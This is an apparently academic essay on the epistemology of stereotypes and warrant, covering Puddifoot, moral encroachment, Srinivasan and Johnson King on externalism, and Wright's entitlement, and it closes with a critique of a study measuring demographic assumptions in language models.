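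In *Stereotypes, Epistemic Dilemmas and Epistemic Dispositions*, the philosopher Katherine Puddifoot accepts that there is a dilemma but doubts that holding a stereotype causes these harms. A student can suffer stereotype threat just by knowing that other people hold the stereotype. Noticing someone's race may be enough to make their face harder to remember. The mental fatigue seems to come from suppressing a stereotype rather than from having one. If these were the only harms, people would do better to let accurate stereotypes guide them.

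### What an accurate stereotype does to the evidence

Puddifoot's *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias* (2017) had already identified a more serious problem with stereotypes, which is that they distort what people notice and remember about an individual. In a 1981 experiment by Cohen, participants watched a film of a woman who wore glasses and drank beer. Participants who believed that she was a librarian were more likely to remember the glasses, while those who believed that she was a waitress were more likely to remember the beer.

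In a 2007 study by Levinson, participants read about a confrontation in a bar. They remembered the main character as more aggressive when his name was Tyronne than when it was William or Kawika, whether or not the aggressive acts were in the story. This effect did not correlate with the participants' stated attitudes about race. In a 1976 study, Duncan showed people a film of one person shoving another. When a black person shoved a white person, 75 per cent of viewers called it violent, compared with 17 per cent when a white person shoved a black person.

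These experiments didn't compare accurate stereotypes with inaccurate ones. Puddifoot infers that accuracy makes no difference, because the distortion comes from the way that a stereotype steers attention and interpretation. This is reasonable, although it leaves open how much of Duncan's result was distortion. If two groups really did differ, viewers ought to treat them somewhat differently. But a difference like the one in the valley would raise a 17 per cent chance of violence only to about 30 per cent. (Duncan's figures are shares of viewers and not probabilities, so the comparison is rough. A small change in expectation can tip many people who were nearly undecided.)

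One can also object that stereotypes help people to remember more. Cohen's participants remembered 7 per cent more about the woman if they learned her job before they saw the film. Puddifoot answers that a small, balanced set of facts is often better than a larger, slanted one. A hiring panel, for example, may remember that a woman took maternity leave but forget that she spent a semester at a prestigious institution abroad. However, the later chapter notes that people sometimes remember what contradicts a stereotype better, so the slant doesn't always go the same way.

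Suppose the shopkeeper's belief about left-handed people makes their innocent movements look furtive, so that 6 per cent of honest left-handed customers seem to glance around instead of 3 per cent. Out of 1,000 left-handed customers, 48 thieves and about 55 honest people will seem to her to glance around. A left-handed customer who seems to do so is therefore a thief only 47 per cent of the time, but she will think the chance is 63 per cent because she doesn't know she is misreading people. She is counting handedness twice, once as a statistic and once through its effect on what she sees.

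Her brother, who also works in the shop, ignores handedness and sees the glances correctly. If a tenth of the customers are left-handed, he will put the chance at 48 per cent for anyone who glances around, but for left-handed customers who do so it is 63 per cent. His estimate for them is about as far below the truth as hers is above it. She would do better than he does if her perception were less distorted, and worse if it were more so.

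Puddifoot claims only that ignoring a real difference is often the better choice, and allows that a stereotype can help when one has no other information. Puddifoot's example asks whether a randomly chosen woman is a scientist. People who associate science with men will correctly answer that she probably isn't, but the same answer would be right for a randomly chosen man. The association would be more useful for guessing the sex of a randomly chosen scientist. Puddifoot cites a figure of 13 per cent for women's share of the people working in the sciences in the United Kingdom in 2014, so guessing "a man" would have been right 87 times in 100. The stereotype also couldn't distort anyone's view of the evidence about this scientist, because nobody has any.

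A warranted belief about a group therefore doesn't make the beliefs it leads to warranted. In *Bias and Knowledge*, Beeghly similarly argues that the stereotype that women are empathetic may well be true and supported by evidence, but that judgements relying on it could still be unreliable. On Burge's account, whether such judgements are warranted also depends on how the stereotype affects attention and memory as they are formed.

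### Whether moral stakes raise the standard

If the attendants at the Cosmos Club had worn ordinary suits, the woman would have had no defeater, and her belief that Franklin was an attendant would have been 93 per cent likely to be true. Some philosophers, including Rima Basu and Renée Jorgensen Bolinger, hold that she might still lack sufficient warrant, because the moral stakes of a belief affect how much evidence it needs. If this view, called moral encroachment, is right, the apparent conflict between ethics and the theory of knowledge disappears, because the moral problem with her belief also makes it epistemically deficient.

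On Bolinger's version, anyone who accepts a proposition risks being wrong, and the worse a mistake would be, the better she must be able to rule it out. Conclusions drawn from group statistics tend to place this risk on particular people. Someone who assumes that black men at the club are attendants will be wrong about only two men in 30, but will always be wrong about Franklin. Puddifoot's chapter describes the real case of Alexandra Wilson, a black barrister in the United Kingdom, who has said that people at court have repeatedly mistaken her for a defendant.

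The belief that the left-handed customer is a thief is unjustified whatever the moral stakes, since 8 per cent is too low on any view. Moral stakes matter only where the evidence would otherwise be good enough. A master's thesis, *Why Are Some Statistical Generalizations Epistemically Risky*, objects that most defenders of moral encroachment assume that the statistical evidence is good and then look for the fault in the moral circumstances. Often the evidence is worse than it looks, for the reasons Munton and Puddifoot give, and no appeal to morality is needed.

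That reply doesn't help with the club where everyone wears a suit, if the woman sees and remembers everything correctly. Begby would accept that her belief can fit the evidence and still wrong Franklin. According to McKenna, Begby's book makes the same claim about automated tools that use demographic data to predict which offenders will break the law again. Begby finds it hard to say what is epistemically wrong with relying on these tools when human judgement is far less reliable. But the resulting sentences are unjust, because white offenders are more likely to get lenient ones.

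Another problem is that the woman can insult Franklin without outright believing that he is an attendant. If she merely thinks it 93 per cent likely, she may still hand him her coat check. To prevent this, moral encroachment would have to apply to expectations too, and she would have to think it less likely than the figures show. Otherwise, moral encroachment must apply to her actions, and then it is no longer a standard for belief.

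Entitlement seems incompatible with moral encroachment. Burge doesn't say exactly how reliable a source has to be, so one could suggest that the moral stakes set the level. But for him warrant makes a belief a good route to truth, and the humiliation of being mistaken for an attendant doesn't make the woman's belief any less likely to be true. If 28 of the 30 grey coats in the cloakroom belonged to attendants, she would have equally good grounds for believing that a certain grey coat was an attendant's. If only one of these two beliefs had warrant, warrant would no longer measure how well placed a belief is to be true.

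Burge can still hold that the stakes affect whether to act on a belief. High stakes can make it sensible to act on an unwarranted belief, as the rabbit does, and they can also make it wrong to act on a warranted one. The woman's 93 per cent also isn't enough for knowledge, so even if she may believe that Franklin is an attendant, she can't claim to know it when she gives him an order.

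## How other theories judge the same beliefs

Moral encroachment adds a condition to warrant. Other theories differ from Burge's on what warrant consists in, so they can imply different verdicts on a belief even when nothing moral depends on it.

Evidentialists, such as Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, hold that a belief is justified if it fits the believer's evidence. James Pryor and Michael Huemer hold that what seems true is warranted by default. If there seems to be an apple on the table, one has some warrant for believing it until a reason for doubt turns up. Pryor is mainly concerned with perception, while Huemer applies the idea to anything that seems true. For process reliabilists, such as Alvin Goldman and Jack Lyons, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. ("Justified" here means what Burge calls "warranted".)

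Srinivasan's *Radical Externalism* (2020) adds a third test case to the child who sees an apple and the traveller who asks the way. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner at the home of a white friend from university. The friend's father is polite, generous with the wine and interested in her, but she comes away convinced that he is racist against Arabs. When she thinks back over the evening, she can't find anything he did that would justify this. She says she "just knows". In fact he is racist, and she picked up on subtle cues without realising it.

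For the fourth case, suppose that the man on the train grew up in a family that taught him to feel that people who look like the stranger are dangerous, though such people are no more dangerous than anyone else.

| Belief | Evidentialism | Warrant by default | Process reliabilism | Burge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child: "There is an apple" | Warranted, if experiences are evidence | Warranted | Warranted | Warranted |
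| Traveller: "It's the second street on the left" | Warranted, if he has evidence that directions are usually right | Warranted, for Huemer | Warranted, if believing directions is reliable | Warranted |
| Nour: "My host is racist" | Doubtful | Warranted, for Huemer | Warranted | Warranted |
| Man on the train: "That stranger is threatening" | Possibly warranted | Warranted, for Huemer | Not warranted | Not warranted |

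Evidentialists can accept the child's belief only if they accept that an experience can be evidence, which is close to the disputed claim that perceptions are reasons. The traveller's belief is less of a problem for them, since most adults have some experience of asking for directions.

Nour's belief and that of the man on the train are harder to tell apart. Both people are sure, and neither can name anything that the person they are judging did. On Huemer's view, both beliefs are warranted by default, because each seems true to the person who holds it and neither person has a reason for doubt yet. An evidentialist might even prefer the man's belief if his parents told him throughout his childhood that such people are dangerous, because he would then have some testimony to support it, while Nour has nothing to cite. An evidentialist could count the cues that Nour registered unconsciously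 as evidence, but that wouldn't make the man's belief any worse. Most people will want to say that Nour's belief is better than the man's. Reliabilists and Burge can say so, because her way of detecting racism works and his way of detecting danger doesn't.

Reliabilists can still disagree with Burge about Nour if she moves. Suppose she notices nine in ten racist hosts and wrongly suspects one in 50 of the others. Where she grew up, 200 hosts in 1,000 are racist. She suspects 180 of them and 16 of the rest, so 92 per cent of her suspicions are correct. Then she moves to a city where only 20 hosts in 1,000 are racist. She suspects 18 of them and about 20 of the rest, so fewer than half of her suspicions are correct, although she is as good as ever at noticing racism. A reliabilist who measures reliability where the believer is now will say her suspicions are no longer justified. On Burge's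 account she is still entitled to them, at least until she learns how rare racist hosts are in the city.

### Srinivasan's argument from bad ideology

Srinivasan uses the case of Nour to argue against internalism, the view that two people whose minds are internally alike are equally justified in their beliefs. Evidentialists and defenders of warrant by default are usually internalists. Reliabilists and Burge are externalists, since they think facts outside the believer's mind also matter.

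Philosophers on both sides tend to think that the best-known thought experiments favour internalism. In one, by Laurence BonJour, Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence that he is, or that anyone could be. He comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour calls this belief irrational and irresponsible, because from Norman's own point of view it is only a hunch. Srinivasan points out that Nour is in the same position, with a reliable power that she knows nothing about and nothing to cite in support of her belief. Yet it seems natural to say that her belief is justified, and even that she knows her host is racist. An internalist who denies that Norman's belief is justified must therefore deny that Nour's is, or find a difference between the two cases.

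Srinivasan argues in the same way with two other cases. In one, Charles, who comes from a working-class family, is a new fellow of an Oxford college. One colleague is surprised that he is "so well-spoken", and others call him "Chavvy Charles" behind his back. The Master of the college, whose own family was working-class, assures him that this is harmless fun and that he is being oversensitive. Charles still believes that the college is classist. In the other case, Mary sees a red sculpture in a gallery. An assistant tells her, falsely, that a hidden light is making it look red, and she ignores him. Most philosophers think Mary loses her justification when she hears this, but Srinivasan thinks Charles keeps his.

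Radha lives in rural India with a husband who beats her. Her parents, elders and friends all say she must deserve it, and after careful thought she agrees. Srinivasan says that Radha's circumstances excuse her belief but don't justify it. Yet Radha has used her evidence as well as a brain in a vat can use its own, and internalists think the brain's beliefs are justified.

Srinivasan explains these verdicts by what she calls bad ideology, widespread false beliefs that help to sustain a system of oppression and are sustained by it. When we think about people in such conditions, we care more about whether they are in touch with the truth than about whether they have been conscientious. On this view, justification depends partly on the society a person lives in, not just on individual effort, and Radha's society has cut her off from the truth about her own situation.

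Ideology may not explain the verdict about Nour. In a blog post, Schwarz suggests changing the story so that the host isn't racist but has Asperger's, which shows only in subtle behaviour. If Nour could sense this just as reliably, many people would probably call her belief good as well, though nobody is oppressing her. The verdict on Radha also raises doubts. Srinivasan compares her with a woman who falsely believes, on the word of family and friends, that she deserves the last slice of cake. Srinivasan expects internalists to be more willing to call this woman's belief justified. Perhaps they would be, but the difference could simply reflect how terrible Radha's situation is. Srinivasan thinks internalists who want to explain the verdicts away would do best to argue that the cases are too politically charged for our intuitions to be reliable.

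Burge's account doesn't treat each of these pairs alike. If someone gave Norman his power overnight, it has no history in which it was reliable, whereas Nour's sense for racism presumably developed among people who showed it. So Burge can accept her belief and reject his. He can also separate Radha from the brain in a vat. The brain's vision may have taken shape in an ordinary world, but Radha's ideas about what wives deserve took shape under the very ideology that distorts them. (As with Solomon, who took his view of women from his village, this requires describing her source narrowly.)

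Burge disagrees with Srinivasan about Charles. The Master is an apparently well-informed witness, and Charles has no explanation of why the Master would be wrong, so on Burge's account Charles has a defeater that he can't just ignore. Srinivasan's verdict requires a purer externalism, on which misleading evidence can't defeat justification that comes from a reliable source. As she acknowledges, few externalists accept this view.

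A reliability standard also counts as justified some beliefs that ideology has made true. Srinivasan describes a man who expects his wife to be submissive and treats her accordingly, so that she becomes submissive. His belief about her is true, and it comes from a method that reliably gives true beliefs in such cases. Srinivasan is inclined to call it justified, and finds it disturbing that oppression can produce beliefs that are both true and justified. A defender of Burge can agree that the belief is justified, as long as the man doesn't also conclude that women are submissive by nature.

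### The internalist reply

In *Radical Internalism*, Zoë Johnson King (2020) agrees with Srinivasan that oppression distorts what people believe, but thinks internalism is the better response. Johnson King offers a dilemma about Nour, who either has some grasp of her own reliability or doesn't. If Nour has no idea that people can sense racism, and the thought that her host is racist just pops into her head, it is hard to see why she believes it, and her belief looks less good. But people who have often met with prejudice usually know, at least roughly, that they are good at spotting it. If Nour knows this, she has something in her own mind that supports her belief, and an internalist can call it justified.

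The second half of the dilemma is persuasive, because we tend to imagine Nour as someone who has been through this before. The first half also counts against the child's belief, since she has no idea how reliable her eyes are. An internalist can answer that the child at least has an experience of an apple, but this doesn't help with the birdwatcher if she recognises wrens without being aware of the features she recognises them by. Wright's distinction between having a warrant and being able to claim one may help. If you say that a blue jay has landed on the bird feeder and a friend asks whether you think your eyes are working today, you can't sensibly reply that you have no view. A child can't answer the question, but she can still have a warrant for believing what she sees. Nour might likewise have a warrant without being able to defend it to the friend whose father she suspects.

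Johnson King also objects that Srinivasan's stories are too simple. Each has one kind of oppression and one clear victim, and we are told whose hunches are reliable, as we never are in real life. In a more complicated story, Alice, who is white, has a growing sense that her black colleague Liam speaks to her dismissively because she is a woman. Liam denies it. He tells her that people are always accusing him of aggression because of a stereotype about black men, and reminds her of several occasions when he was especially polite. Alice dismisses all this because she is sure that things are as they seem to her. Johnson King thinks her belief isn't well justified, even if Liam really is sexist and Alice was reliably detecting it all along.

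This seems right, but it doesn't favour internalism over Burge's view. What Liam says gives Alice a warranted reason to doubt her impression, so on his account she is no longer entitled to rely on it without dealing with that reason. Johnson King acknowledges that many externalists would agree about Alice. The story counts against Srinivasan's purer externalism, and it also makes the verdict on Charles look less secure, because he dismisses the Master much as Alice dismisses Liam.

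Johnson King argues that the comparison between Radha and the brain in a vat fails. We are inclined to call the brain's belief that it has hands justified because an ordinary person could have exactly the same experiences and be right. But nobody in a situation just like Radha's could deserve to be beaten, because whether someone deserves a beating depends on the facts of the situation, which would be the same. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle whether Radha's belief is justified. Johnson King allows that it may be somewhat justified in some versions of the story. People who think it clearly isn't will still prefer an externalist theory.

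Johnson King's own view is that people earn the right to a belief by doing the work it calls for, such as looking for gaps and distortions in their evidence. They should be humble about kinds of oppression they don't suffer, giving extra weight to the testimony of those who do, and bolder about the kinds they know at first hand. This is good advice for Alice and for the man on the train. But as a general condition on warrant, it would deny warrant to the child, who has done no such work. Burge asks more of people who can do more, so he can expect this kind of care from Alice without expecting it from a four-year-old.

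### Wright's right to trust

Johnson King uses "entitlement" for a right that people earn, whereas Crispin Wright uses it for a right that they have without gathering evidence. Wright's half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies 2004) presents his account as a reply to scepticism. Someone who seems to see a hand in front of her concludes that there is a hand, and it follows that there is a material world. A sceptic objects that how things look to her is evidence of a hand only if she already has a warrant for believing in a material world, and that she could only get such a warrant from things like hands. Wright concedes that she may be unable to get evidence for a material world. But he argues that she may still have a warrant for accepting that there is one, because not every warrant has to consist in evidence. Hers may be a right to trust that there is a material world.

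Wright calls an assumption a cornerstone if, without a warrant for it, nobody could rationally claim a warrant for any belief in a whole area of thought.

Everyday inquiries also depend on assumptions that the inquirer hasn't checked. Wright imagines counting the books on a shelf in his office and getting 26. He assumes that his eyes and memory are working, and that books aren't popping in and out of existence while he counts. He could have his eyes tested, but then he would have to trust them to read the optician's report. If every assumption needed checking first, no inquiry could begin.

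He therefore proposes conditions for trusting an assumption without evidence. It must be a presupposition of the inquiry, so that anyone who doubted it would rationally have to doubt the inquiry as well. In addition:

1. We have no sufficient reason to believe that the assumption is false.
2. Any attempt to justify it would rest on further assumptions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

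The inquiry should also be one we can't do without, or one valuable enough to be worth the risk of failure.

In his 2014 paper, Wright contrasts this right with Burge's. On Burge's account, the child is entitled to her belief that there is an apple, while on Wright's she has ordinary evidence for the apple and is entitled to trust that her eyes are working. Whether she has Burge's entitlement depends on facts she might never discover, such as whether she has always been a brain in a vat. Wright wants people to be able to work out by reflection what they are entitled to trust, because otherwise the right would be no use against a sceptic. He doesn't expect a child to do this, and compares her to someone who acts within her rights without knowing what they are.

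Duncan Pritchard and Carrie Jenkins object that Wright has shown only that it is practical to trust such assumptions, not that they are likely to be true. Wright replies that a practical reason can also be an epistemic one if it serves the goal of having true beliefs, but he sees that this may not settle the worry. If a demon offered to teach you powerful methods of mathematical discovery on condition that you first believed some unproved conjecture, you would have a reason to believe it, since doing so would help you discover truths, yet something would still seem wrong with your belief. Burge avoids this difficulty because he never separates a belief's warrant from the reliability of its source, but he also doesn't try to answer the sceptic.

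### Whether a prejudice could pass

Wright recognises that his conditions might let in "bizarre and irrational prejudices", and he tests them with someone who predicts the winners at Newmarket by rolling a pair of dice for each horse. The method presupposes that dice can predict races. But anyone can watch the races and compare the results with the dice, and watching races is more secure than rolling dice, so the second condition isn't met.

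The man on the train fails in the same way. When he judges strangers by how threatening they feel, he presupposes that his feelings are a guide to danger. If he has never heard otherwise, he may meet the first condition. But someone could find out by ordinary means how often the people he fears hurt anybody, so he has no right to trust his feelings without evidence.

The same argument may also apply to the traveller. He can check the passer-by's directions by walking to the second street on the left, and if sight is more secure than a stranger's word, he may have no right to trust this particular stranger without evidence. The general assumption that people mostly tell the truth fits Wright's conditions better, because nobody could check it thoroughly without relying on much of what other people had told them.

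A prejudice is more likely to qualify for entitlement if nothing could count against it. Suppose the members of a sect believe that some of their neighbours have impure souls, and that the faithful can sense which ones. Nobody can check their impressions against the souls themselves. As long as the faithful don't contradict one another, there may be no sufficient reason to call their sense unreliable, nor any more secure way of checking it.

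Wright considers a similar problem about a supposed faculty for learning about other possible worlds. He says we might have a right to trust that the faculty works, but no right to accept a particular theory of what it reveals. This would rule out the sect's theory of souls but might still let its members trust their sense of who is impure. I think the requirement that an inquiry be valuable is a stronger reason to deny the sect entitlement, since nobody needs to know whose soul is impure, though its members would say this knowledge matters more than anything else.

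He admits a related problem with assumptions about what kinds of things exist. His best defence of our belief in matter may be that rational thinkers need some conception of what lies beyond their immediate awareness. But if any such conception will do, he sees no obvious barrier to "wood spirits, ectoplasm, gods". Burge's standard is stricter because it requires a source to be reliable, even if no one can check that it is. If the sect's impressions don't reliably lead to truths about souls, its members aren't entitled to their beliefs.

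Wright also describes a right that comes from having nothing to lose. A starving Robinson Crusoe may act on the assumption that an unfamiliar fruit is edible, since he will die if he doesn't eat it. By the same reasoning, the man on the train may act as if the stranger were dangerous whenever he loses nothing by changing carriages. But he could treat any other passenger the same way, and this wouldn't entitle him to believe that the stranger is dangerous, just as Crusoe needn't believe that the fruit is safe.

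### An experiment on language models

Mothilal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement*, build on Wright's notion by defining social bias as misplaced entitlement, an assumption that a person treats as a cornerstone although evidence can count against it. In their scheme, "People are generally trustworthy" is a cornerstone, but "Only people from group A are generally trustworthy" is a misplaced entitlement. They gave 2,457 biased texts to 12 versions of AI language models and asked who would accept each text and, separately, who would not. A model could name up to ten characteristics of such a person, such as race, gender and age, or answer "Unknown", which they counted as the only warranted answer. A model's score is the average number of unsupported characteristics it named per text. When asked who would accept the texts, GPT-5.1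 with reasoning scored 5.33, because it named characteristics in 83 per cent of its answers and averaged about 6.4 in those answers. OLMo 3.1 with reasoning scored 0.02, and Qwen 3.5 without reasoning scored 0.01. When asked who would reject the texts, GPT-5.1 scored 4.94 and OLMo 3.1 scored 0.24.

Whether "Unknown" is the only warranted answer depends on how the question is read. The models were told to "identify a person" who would accept the text and then describe that person. A model that describes a white American man may simply be giving an example, and some white American men surely do accept such texts. If the question is instead about an unspecified person who accepts the text, Mothilal and colleagues have a good reply. Even if men accept a sexist text more often than women do, it doesn't follow that someone who accepts it is a man. Suppose that 30 per cent of men and 10 per cent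 of women accept it, in a population with equal numbers of each. Then "a man" is right 75 per cent of the time, and a description with six independent characteristics, each that likely, is entirely right only 18 per cent of the time. But anyone who knew the figures would be warranted in answering "probably a man", and the models weren't offered that answer. The scores therefore partly measure how a model understood its instructions. When the experimenters pointed out in two more places that "Unknown" was a valid answer, the GPT-5.1 scores fell substantially, although most models still named characteristics.
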